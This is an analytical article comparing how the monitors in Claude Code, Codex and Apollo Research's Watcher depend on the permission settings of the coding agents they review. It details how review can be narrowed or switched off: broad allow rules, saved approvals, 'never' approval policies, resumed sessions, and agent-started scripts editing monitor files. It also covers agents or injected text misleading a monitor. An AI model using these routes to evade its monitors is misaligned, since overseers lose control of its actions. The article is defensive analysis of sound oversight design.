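# When external monitors inherit the permission settings of the agents they watch

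## What does it mean for a monitor to inherit an agent's permission settings?

A coding agent is a language model that works on software by using tools to run commands, edit files and read the results. A wrong command can delete data or publish a password, so people who run agents limit them with permission settings. These are stored rules and modes that determine which actions the agent can take freely, which need approval and which are forbidden. Many people also use a monitor, a separate model or program that reviews the agent's actions. A monitor inherits the agent's permission settings when those settings also affect how the monitor works, for instance by determining which actions it can review.

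### One tool call, from request to execution

Suppose a user asks an agent to fix a failing test. According to *How Claude Code works*, Anthropic's introduction to its coding agent, the agent would likely run the test suite, read the errors, find and read the relevant source files, edit them, and run the tests again. The model only produces text, so the harness, which is the program around the model, supplies the tools and carries out the calls. *Unrolling the Codex agent loop* (Bolin, 2026) describes this cycle in Codex, OpenAI's coding agent. Each time the harness queries the model, the model returns either a final message or a request for a tool call. If it requests a call, the harness performs it, adds the output to the conversation, and queries the model again, possibly hundreds of times for one task.

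Say the request is `npm test`, the standard command for testing a JavaScript project. Before running it, the harness checks the command against its permission rules. If no rule matches, the current permission mode determines what happens. In a mode that requires approval, the harness shows the user the command and waits. The user can approve it once, refuse it, switch to a mode in which a monitor handles approvals, or approve it and turn off future prompts for `npm test`. The last option creates a rule, which Claude Code saves in a settings file and applies to every later session in the same repository.

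If a monitor handles approvals, the harness sends it the pending command and part of the conversation. If the monitor approves, the harness starts the command, the operating system runs it, inside a sandbox if one is active, and the harness returns the output to the model. If the monitor refuses, the model usually receives a reason and can look for another way to do the job. Products call the monitor at different points in this process. In Codex, according to OpenAI's *Auto-review*, commands start inside the sandbox, and the monitor is called only when the agent asks to go beyond it.

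### Rules, modes and the sandbox

Permission rules come in three types. An allow rule lets a matching action run without a prompt, an ask rule requires approval first, and a deny rule blocks it. The harness enforces all of them, so an instruction in the conversation can change what the model attempts but not what the harness permits.

When two rules match the same command, the order of evaluation matters. Claude Code checks deny rules first, then ask rules, then allow rules, and stops at the first match, regardless of how specific each rule is. In Anthropic's example, a deny rule on all `aws` commands also blocks a harmless listing command that a narrower rule allows. OpenAI's Codex produces much the same result by applying the most restrictive matching rule. However, an allow rule in Codex grants more than one in Claude Code, because it lets the command run outside the sandbox as well as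 without a prompt.

Other products apply rules in a different order, so the effect of adding an allow rule depends on the product. Docker's *Permissions* puts allow rules ahead of ask rules, so a new allow rule can override an existing ask rule. Google's *Policy engine*, for the Gemini command-line agent, gives every rule a priority and applies the one with the highest priority. Administrators' rules rank at the top and built-in rules at the bottom, so a user's allow rule can override a built-in deny rule, which Anthropic's order doesn't allow.

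Permission modes determine how an agent handles actions its rules don't cover. According to Anthropic, Claude Code's manual mode requires approval for most edits, shell commands and network access. Another mode allows file edits in the working directory without approval, and auto mode leaves the remaining decisions to a monitor. A bypass mode turns off nearly all prompts, but deny rules still apply. Auto mode is now the default for interactive sessions in the terminal and the VS Code editor, so a new user may have a monitor without choosing one. Codex instead has approval policies, which can require approval for any command outside a trusted set, only for actions that go outside the sandbox, or never.

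A sandbox is a set of limits on files and network access that the operating system enforces on the agent's commands. OpenAI's *Sandbox* distinguishes this technical boundary from the approval policy, which determines when the agent must stop and ask before crossing it. An allow rule for `npm test`, for example, matches the text of the command, but the project's files determine what the tests do. UT Austin's *Permissions and sandboxing*, a set of teaching slides, explains that rules govern tool calls and not the processes those calls start. A sandbox does cover those processes, because test runners and package managers run under the same limits as the command that launched them.

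Bolin notes that the Codex sandbox applies only to Codex's own shell tool, so tools from outside servers have to enforce their own limits. Codex turns its sandbox on by default, while the UT Austin slides warn students that Claude Code's is off until the user enables it.

### Where the settings are stored

Permission settings rarely sit in one place. Anthropic documents five levels for Claude Code, here from the highest precedence to the lowest:

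| Level | Who normally writes it | Where it applies |
|---|---|---|
| Managed | An administrator | Every machine the organisation deploys it to |
| Session | Whoever starts the agent, on the command line | That session only |
| Project, local | One user, or the harness when the user saves an approval | That user's copy of the project |
| Project, shared | The team, through version control | Every copy of the project |
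| User | One user | All of that user's projects on the machine |

When a setting takes a single value, Claude Code uses the one from the highest level that defines it. The important difference for monitors is that Claude Code merges allow lists from all levels, so each file can add entries but none can remove another file's entries. A deny rule at any level still overrides an allow rule at any other. The allow list in force during a session may have several authors, some of whom may not know the user. Administrators can block rules from lower levels with managed settings, which users and agents cannot override.

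The shared project file deserves some suspicion because anyone who downloads a stranger's repository also downloads the stranger's suggested permissions. Claude Code holds back the file's allow rules until the user accepts a dialog that lists them, but applies its deny and ask rules at once because these only restrict. Google has a project level as well, but warns that policies there have no effect because of a known fault. Anthropic says that Claude Code watches its settings files and applies most edits, including edits to permissions, without a restart, so a change made during a session can affect the rest of it.

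### Which monitors count as external

A blocking monitor reviews an action before it runs and can stop it. Other monitors review the session while it continues or after it ends. The documentation for *Watcher*, a monitor from the AI safety company Apollo Research, describes both kinds. Its blocking monitors intercept single tool calls, and its "trailing" monitors periodically read part of the session in the background, looking for patterns such as an agent drifting off its task. A separate tool lets a security team go through whole sessions later.

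Whether to block an action or review it later depends on how much damage a delay would do. According to Apollo Research's *Announcing Watcher Live*, a later code review can catch a security flaw in new code, and a few minutes' delay does little damage when an agent exaggerates its research results. Private data on its way to the public internet has to be blocked, because nobody can reliably get it back. Later review can use slower and more capable models. It is also less affected by inherited permission settings, because a reviewer that reads the full record of a session will find the actions that the settings allowed as well as those that needed approval, though only after the actions have run.

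An external monitor makes its decisions outside the agent's own model. *Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight* (Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues, 2026) gives OpenAI's reason for the separation. Training optimises the main agent to complete the user's task, which creates pressure to treat an approval step as an obstacle, whereas the monitor only has to decide whether a particular action should run. Anthropic and OpenAI ship external monitors inside their own agent products (Anthropic calls its monitor a classifier, OpenAI a reviewer), while Watcher comes from a third party and attaches to both companies' agents. Even a monitor that runs on a different model from a different company may not be independent, because it can still take its starting point from the agent's settings file.

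### Three forms of inheritance

An ordinary email filter can depend on its user's address book in ways that match the three forms.

Under inherited coverage, the monitor does not review actions that the agent's settings already allow. If the settings contain an allow rule for `npm test`, the tests run and the monitor receives nothing. According to Anthropic's published order of decisions for Claude Code's auto mode, matching rules take effect first, then the harness approves read-only actions and edits in the working directory, and the remaining actions go to the monitor, with exceptions for some sensitive actions. Claude Code suspends very broad allow rules in this mode, such as one that covers all shell commands, but keeps a narrow rule for `npm test`. In Codex, the sandbox mostly determines what the monitor reviews. Trębacz and colleagues illustrate OpenAI's internal use with a snapshot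 of 10,000 actions, of which 9,280 stayed inside the sandbox and 720 went to the monitor. Most of those 9,280 were presumably as routine as a test run, and reviewing every one would take time and money.

With inherited criteria, the monitor reviews every action but treats the agent's settings as evidence of what the user has authorised, much as an email filter might scan every message but score it as safer when the sender is in the address book. OpenAI's *Running Codex safely* says that the monitor can approve even high-risk actions given enough authorisation, and Apollo Research calls authorisation the most important early judgment in scoring an action. Neither has to involve inheritance, since a monitor can look for authorisation in what the user typed during the session. The monitor inherits the agent's settings when it counts an allow rule as the user's authorisation. For example, it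 might approve a push to a shared branch because the settings allow pushes, but the user may have written that rule months ago for a different purpose, or a teammate may have added it to the shared file.

Shared access concerns the filter's own controls. If the filter keeps its list of blocked senders in a folder that any program on the computer can write to, a malicious program can edit the list. A monitor has the same weakness when the agent, or someone steering the agent, can change the monitor's settings or its running process. OpenAI lets individual users write their own policy for the Codex monitor in `config.toml`, a local file that also holds the agent's sandbox mode and approval policy, although an administrator's requirements take precedence. Whether an agent could alter such a file depends on the sandbox and on which paths the harness protects. Claude Code treats its settings folder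 as protected, and in auto mode it has the monitor review writes to that folder even when an allow rule matches.

A monitor can have any one of these without the others. If an administrator fixes both the allow list and the monitor's instructions in managed settings, the monitor still skips whatever the list allows, but neither the user nor the agent can add to the list. This monitor has inherited coverage without shared access. A monitor that reviews every command but approves most of them because the allow list permits them has inherited criteria and full coverage. A monitor that ignores the agent's settings and uses only its own rules has shared access alone if it reads those rules from a file the agent can edit. The distinction matters because fixing one form can leave another in place. For example, moving the monitor's files out of the agent's reach does not make the monitor review the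 actions it skips.

A monitor can skip actions without inheriting the agent's permission settings. Apollo Research reports that automatic checks settle 55% of actions in its internal traffic before any model reviews them. Those checks are part of Watcher, and administrators can lock them, so a new allow rule in the agent's settings does not add to them.

### Who can switch off review

If a monitor skips whatever the settings allow, anyone allowed to edit the settings can also switch off review. Every widening, meaning any change that lets more actions run without review or refusal, then reduces what the monitor checks, even if the person who made the change wasn't thinking about the monitor.

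OpenAI states that when the Codex approval policy is set to "never", the monitor has nothing to review. More often, an agent's settings remove only part of what the monitor would review, and OpenAI cautions that broad rules "often erase the very boundary Auto-review is meant to guard".

Users are the most obvious people to make such a change, since the settings are theirs and each prompt interrupts their work. The agent could also make it, because it routinely edits files and its settings are files. Outsiders without an account on the machine can try by planting a file, such as a settings file in a repository that the user downloads. They can also try prompt injection, which means hiding instructions in content that the agent reads, such as a web page or a code comment, to redirect it. Anthropic removes the results of tool calls from the requests that Claude Code sends to its monitor, so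 that hostile text in a file cannot influence the monitor directly. This precaution does not help when the settings have already let an action through.

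## How do today's monitors use the agent's own settings?

How much a monitor receives depends on whether it runs before or after the agent's permission settings are applied. Anthropic and OpenAI run theirs after, so the monitor receives only the actions the settings leave undecided. Apollo Research has to attach its monitor, Watcher, to other companies' agents, so Watcher runs before the settings are applied in Claude Code but after in Codex.

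### Auto mode reviews what the rules leave over

Anthropic describes the monitor in Claude Code's auto mode as "a second gate that runs after the permissions system". Deny and ask rules apply first, as they do in other modes. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* divides the remaining actions into three tiers.

The first tier covers read-only tools, such as file reads, text searches and code navigation, along with any action that matches one of the user's allow rules. These run immediately. The second tier covers writing and editing files inside the project directory. Anthropic exempts these edits because developers can review them later through version control and waiting for the monitor each time would slow routine coding. The monitor checks only the third tier, which contains the remaining shell commands, web requests, calls to outside tools, file operations outside the project,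 and the launch of subagents (helper agents that take on part of the work).

In the example of the failing test, the agent can find the bug and edit the source file without review, whether or not the user has written any allow rules. Anthropic chose these exemptions. The inherited part of the monitor's coverage comes from the allow rules that users write.

The monitor works in two passes. The first is a quick yes-or-no decision that leans towards blocking. If it flags the action, the second pass reviews the same input with written reasoning, mainly to clear false alarms. When the monitor refuses an action, the agent receives the reason and an instruction not to work around the block. After three refusals in a row, or 20 in one session, Claude Code stops the agent and asks the user. If the user wants a blocked command to run without review in future, Anthropic recommends adding an allow rule,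 so a refusal can lead to wider permissions for the agent.

### The broad rules that auto mode suspends

Many users write broad allow rules while they are still approving actions by hand. A rule that allows every `python` command saves a lot of approval prompts, but it also lets the agent run scripts that can do almost anything the user can do. Anthropic explains that if such rules stayed active in auto mode, the monitor would never receive the commands most capable of causing damage.

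Claude Code sets some permission rules aside when auto mode starts. Anthropic names three kinds: rules that allow all shell commands, rules with a wildcard after a script interpreter such as `python`, `node` or `ruby`, and rules for package manager commands that run scripts. Anthropic's current documentation adds all rules for a Claude Code tool named Monitor, because its commands also go through the shell.

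Anthropic calls the list a best effort based on how people use the product and says any such list will be incomplete. Many ordinary development tools can start other programs, and Anthropic would have to know about each such tool to suspend every rule that grants this ability.

The narrow rules that stay active leave a gap too. Anthropic warns that such a rule can let a destructive argument through, for example a flag or a script path that the rule's author did not anticipate. The monitor never receives the command, so it has no chance to notice the argument. (A narrow rule does not bypass the monitor if the command comes with its own list of permitted network domains.)

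Users can close much of this gap by turning on `classifyAllShell`, which is off by default. It suspends every allow rule for shell commands while auto mode is active, so the monitor reviews all shell commands except deletions of critical paths, which Claude Code handles separately. Commands that used to run instantly are delayed, and each one requires an extra call to the monitor. Allow rules for other kinds of tools stay in place.

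Claude Code treats an ask rule as the user's stated wish to personally approve any action the rule matches, so it shows a prompt even in auto mode. But a rule for `git push` matches only commands that begin with those words, so the user gets no prompt if the agent writes the push in another form. For a firmer checkpoint, Anthropic suggests a hook, a small program that can inspect the full command.

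### What Anthropic's monitor reads

Claude Code removes tool results and the agent's own messages from what it sends to the monitor, leaving only the user's messages and the tool calls. If the monitor saw the agent's messages, the agent might persuade it to make a bad decision, for instance by writing that the user had implicitly approved a deletion.

Anthropic tested other combinations of inputs. A monitor that also received the agent's messages and the tool results did worse on a set of real cases in which an agent had gone beyond its instructions. A version that received only the tool calls missed the fewest dangerous actions, but it blocked things that users had plainly requested. But with the chosen design, if the agent cancels a job whose number the user never mentioned, the monitor cannot tell whether the agent looked the number up or made it up.

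Subagents make it harder to tell what the user authorised. A subagent takes its instructions from the main agent, and those instructions appear in its session where the user's messages would normally be, so every task would look authorised. The monitor therefore checks each task when the main agent hands it over, while it can still compare the task with the user's actual request. It reviews the subagent's actions again before the results go back to the main agent.

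The monitor also reads `CLAUDE.md`, a file of project instructions, rather than permission settings, that the agent loads. According to Anthropic, a line such as "never force push" steers both the agent and the monitor. The file often arrives with the repository, so the people who write it can influence the monitor's judgement. Anthropic's example is a prohibition, which can only make the monitor stricter. A line that gives permission would be more concerning if the monitor treated it as coming from the user.

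### Who writes the policy in auto mode

Anthropic supplies a fixed template with instructions for how the monitor should work out what an action does and interpret the user's intentions. Users can add to four lists in the template. The entries are ordinary sentences, such as a description of the company's servers, rather than patterns for matching commands.

| List | What it contains | What can override it |
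|---|---|---|
| `environment` | Repositories, domains and storage that the monitor should trust, and places it should treat as sensitive | Not applicable |
| `hard_deny` | Actions to block in all cases | Nothing |
| `soft_deny` | Destructive actions to block by default | An `allow` entry or an explicit request from the user |
| `allow` | Exceptions to `soft_deny` | `hard_deny` |

An explicit request authorises an action only if it describes the action itself. "Force-push this branch" authorises a force push (overwriting the branch's history on the server), but "clean up the repo" does not. By default, the monitor trusts only the working directory and the remote addresses that the repository already uses, and it treats sending data anywhere else as a possible leak.

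The monitor's lists are separate from the allow, ask and deny rules that the harness enforces, so an allow rule for pushes does not count as an `allow` entry for the monitor. Users can keep both their personal monitor entries and their own permission rules in `~/.claude/settings.json`. Claude Code does not read the monitor's lists from either of the project's settings files, because a downloaded repository or a build step could otherwise add its own exceptions.

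A custom list in the user's file keeps Anthropic's built-in entries only if it includes the text `"$defaults"`. A user who adds one entry to `soft_deny` and forgets this text discards every built-in entry in that list, including those on force pushes, production deployments and attempts to bypass auto mode. Users cannot remove entries that an administrator supplies, but a user's `allow` entry can override an administrator's `soft_deny` entry.

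Permission settings can also affect the monitor's policy indirectly. The command `/auto-mode-setup` drafts `environment` entries, and sometimes rules, which the user accepts or discards as a whole. Claude Code bases the draft on the project's instructions and configuration, the hosts and commands from recent sessions, and the user's existing allow rules. An allow rule from months ago can therefore influence what the monitor treats as trusted. This is a mild form of inherited criteria, since the user has to approve the draft first. After saving, the command also offers to delete allow rules that approve destructive commands, which would narrow the agent's permissions.

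Auto mode also has some shared access, because the monitor's lists are stored in a file on the user's machine. Claude Code limits this access by protecting its settings folder, and the monitor's default rules require it to block changes to the agent's own permission configuration.

### Auto-review waits at the edge of the sandbox

Codex starts with a sandbox rather than a list of safe tools. The sandbox allows either reading only or both reading and writing in the workspace, and requests to do more go to the monitor instead of a person. OpenAI calls this "a reviewer swap, not a permission grant" because turning on Auto-review does not add writable folders, open the network or weaken protected paths.

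Five kinds of request reach the monitor:

- a command that asks to run outside the sandbox's limits
- a network request that the sandbox or policy blocks
- a file edit outside the writable folders
- a call to an outside tool whose annotations or configured approval mode require approval
- a visit to a new website with the agent's browser

Requests to control desktop applications still go to the user.

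Nearly every item on this list depends on a setting. The user's choice of writable folders determines which edits need approval, and the network setting determines which connections do. `npm test` runs without review under the default sandbox as long as the tests stay within its limits. A push to GitHub needs the network, so it goes to the monitor unless the user has a rule that allows pushes. Such a rule lets the push leave the sandbox without an approval request, so the monitor doesn't review it.

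Under this arrangement, a rule that allows every command beginning with `python` lets any Python script run outside the sandbox without review. OpenAI therefore recommends precise rules, such as ones for `cargo test` or `pnpm run lint`, and advises against broad ones, such as those for `python` or `curl`. Claude Code suspends broad rules when its monitor takes over, but OpenAI's description of Auto-review mentions no such step. Keeping the rules narrow is up to the user or an administrator.

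Auto-review also depends on the approval policy. It works when the policy is "on-request", or when a more detailed policy still produces a request for the kind of action in question. If a detailed policy turns off requests for one category, the monitor no longer reviews actions in that category but still reviews the others.

OpenAI treats this inheritance as a feature. When too many harmless actions need review, it recommends changing the boundary, by adding a few writable folders or some narrow rules, instead of having the monitor approve the same requests repeatedly. This makes sense for a scratch folder, but it also means that the usual way to reduce unnecessary reviews is to loosen the settings that determine what Auto-review checks.

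### What the Codex monitor reads and which settings it runs under

OpenAI made nearly the opposite choice from Anthropic about what to show the monitor. The Codex monitor receives a compact record of the session that includes the user's messages, the agent's visible messages, and relevant tool calls with their results, but not the agent's hidden reasoning. The monitor can often tell from this record where a job number came from, which Anthropic's monitor cannot do. But the record also contains text from files and the agent's own account of what it is doing, either of which may be misleading. Trębacz and colleagues report that testers at OpenAI found ways to mislead the monitor into approving commands the user had not approved, though they do not link this to the monitor's access to tool results.

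According to Trębacz and colleagues, the monitor weighs the user's intent, the environment, the security policy and the likely effect of the action. They do not list the user's command rules among this evidence, so they do not document the monitor inheriting its criteria from those rules.

The monitor has its own written policy. The default version is public, and an organisation can replace the part that concerns its environment. OpenAI recommends that users who write their own version start from a complete copy of the default. OpenAI's *Managed configuration* describes how administrators can use requirements to set the review policy, the choice of reviewer and the approval policy so that users cannot override them.

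The monitor is itself a Codex agent, so it must also run under some settings. As of May 2026, OpenAI's documentation only partly explains which ones. It says the monitor can make read-only checks to gather missing context but rarely does. It does not say whether the monitor loads the user's or the project's command rules, or inherits the session's sandbox and network settings. OpenAI says Auto-review leaves the sandbox, approval policy and network limits unchanged, but this refers to the main agent.

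Whether the monitor uses the agent's settings would affect how independent it is. If it loaded the user's command rules, a broad rule could apply to the monitor's own checks as well as to the agent's commands. If it used the session's network settings, giving the agent network access would also give it to the monitor. Either would change what the monitor could do while examining requests, but not which requests it receives. The code is public, so an organisation that depends on the monitor's independence can check which settings its installed version uses.

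Codex does keep one kind of user permission separate from the settings. When the monitor refuses an action, the user can approve that exact action for one retry. The monitor reviews the retry with the user's approval in the record, and can still refuse if its policy forbids such actions outright. An allow rule, by contrast, exempts all matching commands from review until someone deletes the rule. Like Claude Code, Codex limits repeated attempts. It interrupts the agent's turn after three refusals in a row, or after ten among the last 50 reviews in that turn.

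### How hooks and permission rules combine

Apollo Research does not control either agent's harness, so Watcher connects through hooks, which are commands that the harness runs at set moments, such as just before a tool call. According to Anthropic's *Automate actions with hooks*, Claude Code's harness passes the tool's name and arguments to the hook, which can return "deny", "ask" or "allow", or no decision. Anthropic's documentation puts hooks first in the order of checks, before deny rules, ask rules and the permission mode.

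In Claude Code, a hook's "deny" blocks the action in every permission mode, including bypass mode. A hook's "allow" skips the usual approval prompt, but deny and ask rules still apply, including those set by an administrator. If several hooks give different answers, Claude Code follows the most restrictive one.

Anthropic documents an exception for mods, a kind of Claude Code extension. A mod can approve a call that a hook has blocked if the machine has no managed settings and the user isn't logged in through a Team or Enterprise account.

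A single setting can also turn off all hooks except those in managed settings, which keep running unless an administrator turns them off there. If the project's and user's settings files disagree about this setting, the project's file takes precedence. A hook that crashes usually does not stop the agent's action unless it is configured to block on failure.

### Watcher in front of Claude Code's settings

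Watcher places its Claude Code hooks in the user's settings file. With these hooks in place, it evaluates every tool call Claude Code proposes, according to Apollo Research's *Blocking and trailing review*. An allow rule for `npm test` does not hide the command from Watcher, because the hook runs before Claude Code checks the rule.

The evaluation has up to five stages, and most calls stop at an early one:

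1. Watcher checks whether its settings give the tool a fixed answer: always allow, always deny or always ask. A fixed answer overrides everything below, so "always allow" also switches off any deny rules for that tool.
2. Watcher's own command rules can allow the call, deny it, send it to a person or require a model to grade it.
3. A small, fast model scores the call. It can approve a call with a low score, but it cannot refuse one.
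4. A stronger model gives the remaining calls a score from 1 to 10. Watcher compares the score with the thresholds for that tool and allows the call, refuses it or refers it to a person.
5. The person answers in the agent's own permission prompt.

Watcher's own rules can also leave gaps. Built-in rules approve `npm test` and other common test and build commands without a model. Apollo Research's *Organization settings* explains how administrators can send these commands for grading instead. `npm test` may therefore run without model review under either product, although under Watcher this does not depend on an allow rule in Claude Code.

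If the user's settings allow a push but Watcher judges it dangerous, Watcher blocks the push in "enforce" mode. Apollo Research's documentation does not say what happens in the opposite case, when Watcher approves a command that Claude Code's own rules deny or require a prompt for. Under Anthropic's rules for hooks, if Watcher passes on its approval as a hook's "allow", a deny rule should still block the command and an ask rule should still produce a prompt. The stricter verdict would then apply in both cases.

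This independence lasts only while Watcher is making decisions. In its "observe" mode, Watcher grades calls and records what it would have done, but the agent's permission settings decide what runs. When an administrator pauses Watcher, or when the machine has no valid sign-in, every call goes through the agent's normal permission process, where the user's allow rules take full effect again. After repeated failures to reach Watcher's server, calls that need a grade also go through that process for about a minute.

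Apollo Research's Watcher handles some failures without falling back on the agent's settings. In "enforce" mode, if the Watcher program on the machine has stopped, calls that need a grade wait for it, and then Watcher's hook refuses them. If the program is running but grading fails, the default is to ask a person.

### Watcher behind Codex's settings

According to Apollo Research's *Supported agents*, Codex sends Watcher its approval requests rather than every tool call. An action inside the workspace that Codex does not consider dangerous runs before Watcher can make a decision about it. Watcher still records the action and, in "observe" mode, grades it afterwards. In "enforce" mode, Watcher does not grade it individually.

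Codex's saved approvals have the same effect. When a user answers a prompt with "Yes, and don't ask again", Codex saves a rule for commands that start the same way and stops sending requests for them, so Watcher receives none. Watcher has its own rules, models and settings files, but it still inherits its coverage from Codex. A single answer in one company's product therefore narrows the coverage of another company's monitor, possibly without the user realising it.

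Apollo Research reduces the problem by managing some of Codex's settings. Watcher sets the approval policy so that Codex requests approval before running commands it classifies as dangerous and whenever the agent needs to leave the sandbox. In "enforce" mode, Watcher also keeps the sandbox on, because without it there would be far fewer requests to review. An optional Codex tool lets the agent request network access or extra folders for the rest of a session. Watcher always refuses these requests and tells the agent to request approval for the specific command instead. The review stages also differ slightly, because an allow rule in Watcher cannot approve a request from Codex. The request goes to a model unless Watcher's settings always allow that tool.

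These measures fail if a session runs under a policy that never asks for approval, because Watcher then reviews none of the session's calls before they run. Apollo Research says that Codex's non-interactive command always uses such a policy. Codex also saves the policy with each conversation, and when the user resumes one, the saved policy overrides the one Watcher configured. Watcher marks the calls in these sessions as unreviewed, so a security team can at least find them afterward.

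Apollo Research claims that one advantage of Watcher over the built-in monitors is that a company can define its policies once and apply them to every agent. The rules do carry over, but the commands Watcher checks against them depend on the agent. If a user has saved an approval for a command in both Claude Code and Codex, Watcher evaluates the command in Claude Code but never receives it in Codex.

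Codex users can also combine the two monitors. With the "Approve for me" option on, Watcher still reviews each request first, and OpenAI's monitor then answers those that Watcher would otherwise refer to a person. The option doesn't change the sandbox.

### Where Watcher gets its criteria and keeps its settings

Watcher's models read the recorded conversation, which Apollo Research describes as the user's messages and the agent's tool calls with their arguments. They do not receive tool output, and they do not open files in the repository. Apollo Research does not mention the agent's allow rules in this input, so nothing documented suggests that Watcher treats a rule as the user's authorisation.

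Shared access is harder to avoid. Apollo Research's *Client* lists the files that contain Watcher's hooks and settings, all in the user's home directory. For Claude Code, the hooks are in the same file as the user's own permission rules. The agent normally runs with the user's access, so it can write to these files.

Watcher's built-in rules therefore require a person's approval when the agent tries to edit these files directly. A Watcher profile that turns off review for a tool removes this protection for that tool. Apollo Research also warns that a script or build step started by the agent can still change the files. Stronger protection has to come from outside the user's account, and Apollo Research's *MDM rollout* describes how administrators can put the hooks in files that ordinary users cannot edit.

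### The three systems compared

Watcher has two rows here because its coverage depends on the agent.

| System | Inherited coverage | Inherited criteria | Shared access |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Code auto mode | Yes. Narrow allow rules skip the monitor, while Claude Code suspends the broad rules it recognises. | Indirect. The setup command can use allow rules to draft the monitor's policy. | Partial. Users' policy entries and permission rules share a file, but the monitor reviews the agent's edits to it. |
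| Codex Auto-review | Yes. The sandbox, approval policy and command rules decide which requests reach the monitor. | None documented. | Partial. A user's review policy shares a file with the agent's settings, but administrators' requirements take precedence. |
| Watcher on Claude Code | No, while Watcher is enforcing its decisions. The agent's settings take over when it is paused or signed out. | None documented. | Yes, by default. The agent's direct edits need a person's approval, but scripts it starts can change the files. |
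| Watcher on Codex | Yes. Watcher receives only what Codex asks about, although it manages some of the settings that decide this. | None documented. | Yes, by default, with the same protection and the same gap. |

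## What is gained and what is lost when a monitor defers to those settings?

A monitor that defers to the agent's settings reviews fewer actions. The user waits less, pays less and sees fewer mistaken refusals, but the monitor cannot stop a dangerous action that it never receives. Whether this is a good trade depends mostly on which actions the settings exempt from review.

### The case for deferring

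The strongest argument for deferring is that the user has consented. A user who writes an allow rule for `npm test` has already given the agent specific permission to run the project's tests. A monitor that refuses the command overrides that permission based on a model's estimate of what the user wants. Rules are also more predictable than models, because they give the same answer every time and the user can read them. Cursor, which makes a code editor with its own agent and monitor, ran its monitor repeatedly to find cases where its answers varied, and then tightened the monitor.

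A monitor that reviewed every action would also review a lot of routine work. In OpenAI's snapshot of 10,000 actions, only 720 went to the monitor, which approved 713 and denied 7. After four of the denials, the agent found a safer way to continue, and after the other three it stopped and asked the user. Under manual approval, people would have had to answer all 720 requests. Trębacz and colleagues call the snapshot illustrative and say the ratios depend on the environment and the sandbox configuration.

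Watcher's own rules settle 55% of actions, and only about 6% of all actions in Apollo Research's internal traffic reach the more expensive of Watcher's two models.

The time that reviews take is a real drawback. *Shall We Approve?* (2026) tests a monitor that first runs each command in a sandbox and reads a report of its effects, and the median decision took 3.2 seconds. At that speed, the 720 reviews in OpenAI's snapshot would add up to about 38 minutes of waiting, and 10,000 reviews would take almost nine hours. These figures are rough because OpenAI's monitor may be faster or slower, and the waiting would be spread over many sessions.

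Cost matters less. The monitor in *Shall We Approve?* cost about two cents per task. Apollo Research estimates that Watcher adds 3–5% to the cost of running the agent and 6–8% to the time, while its Lite configuration adds 1–3% to the cost and 8–12% to the time. Anthropic predicted a small effect on cost and latency when it introduced the feature in *Auto mode for Claude Code*. It has since stopped charging Pro, Max, Ultra and Team subscribers for the monitor's work, according to its *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026). Enterprise and API customers still pay for it under the terms in Anthropic's *Choose a permission mode*.

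Vendors can also save time without giving up review. When Claude Code's monitor approves a network connection from the sandbox, the harness reuses that approval for the same host. Unlike an allow rule, the approval expires when new content enters the conversation or the permission rules change.

Reviewing every action would also produce more false alarms. OpenAI's monitor refused about 1% of the actions it reviewed. If it had reviewed all 10,000 actions and refused them at the same rate, it would have refused about 97 instead of 7, although it would probably refuse routine actions inside the sandbox less often. Trębacz and colleagues report that some users get frustrated with approval requests and switch to Full Access, a Codex mode with no sandbox or approval requests. Anthropic says the company Gusto adopted auto mode because permission fatigue was pushing its engineers toward skipping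 checks entirely. More false alarms could likewise lead users to turn the monitor off, which is worse than having it review only some of the dangerous actions.

However, this evidence is mostly about prompts that people have to answer. A monitor's refusal normally goes back to the agent, and OpenAI says that Codex finds an acceptable alternative after more than half of refusals. Cursor's monitor blocks about 4% of the actions it reviews, yet users are interrupted in only about 7% of chats. False alarms from a monitor are therefore a weaker reason to exempt actions than experience with manual approval might suggest.

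### What an allow rule consents to

The consent argument has a weakness too. A user consents to what they expect a command to do, but a rule matches only the text of the command.

*Shall We Approve?* describes two tasks in which Claude Code's auto mode let a harmful command run that was exactly what the user had requested. One command ran a deployment tool that also overwrote a source file, and the other ran a database migration that also dropped three tables. The study's own monitor blocked both because it had the report of their effects, and the agent then finished both tasks safely. An allow rule for either command would have removed this chance to notice the problem.

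In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, its own monitor identified the danger but wrongly inferred that the user had agreed to it. It might treat "clean up the PR" as permission to force-push, or treat approval of one action as covering a similar one later. An allow rule turns one earlier approval into permission for every later match, which is close to the inference that Anthropic counts as an error in its monitor.

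Some saved approvals may reflect habit more than a deliberate decision. In *From Delegation to Action Approval* (2026), 64% of 203 developers said they often approve at least one type of agent action without close review.

### How coverage limits what a monitor can catch

Vendors usually publish a monitor's recall, which is the share of dangerous actions put before the monitor that it catches. A user needs to know how many of all the dangerous actions it catches, including those it never receives:

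**Share of dangerous actions caught = share that reaches the monitor × the monitor's recall**

The example below starts with a recall of 0.89, the figure Anthropic published in August 2026. It also assumes that 60% of dangerous actions reach the monitor. This number is hypothetical because Anthropic, OpenAI and Apollo Research do not give the actual share for ordinary use.

| Dangerous actions that reach the monitor | Recall | Dangerous actions caught |
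|---|---|---|
| 100% | 0.89 | 89% |
| 60% (hypothetical) | 0.89 | About 53% |
| 60% (hypothetical) | 0.95 | 57% |

Raising the monitor's recall from 0.89 to 0.95 would be a large improvement in the model, removing more than half of its misses. But with 60% coverage, it would raise the overall share caught by less than four percentage points, and even a perfect monitor could catch only 60%. Raising coverage from 60% to 64% would add about as much without any change to the model.

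The first factor counts only dangerous actions. OpenAI's monitor reviewed 7.2% of the actions in the snapshot, but it may have received a larger share of the dangerous ones. Most of the 9,280 unreviewed actions were probably harmless. A rule that exempts a code formatter from review could remove thousands of harmless runs and barely change the monitor's coverage of dangerous actions, while a rule that exempts all `python` commands could remove far fewer actions and lower that coverage much more.

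The recall figure also has to reflect the actions that reach the monitor. If the settings let the easy cases through and send only the difficult ones to the monitor, its recall in use will be lower than its recall on a test set that contains both.

False alarms are calculated the same way. The share of harmless actions that the monitor blocks equals the share it reviews times its false positive rate, which is the fraction of reviewed harmless actions that it blocks. Exempting actions from review therefore reduces both false alarms and catches, so a good exemption covers many harmless actions and very few dangerous ones.

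*SWE-BENIGN* (2026), a dataset of 4,000 harmless tool calls from real Claude Code sessions, gives some idea of which calls allow rules would affect. Under auto mode's routing, 2,110 of the calls would go to the monitor, including all 2,051 shell commands. All 1,008 file reads and most of the file edits would skip it. The routing test did not include any user's allow rules. Such rules would mostly reduce the number of shell commands the monitor reviews, and these are also the calls where a wrong action can do the most damage.

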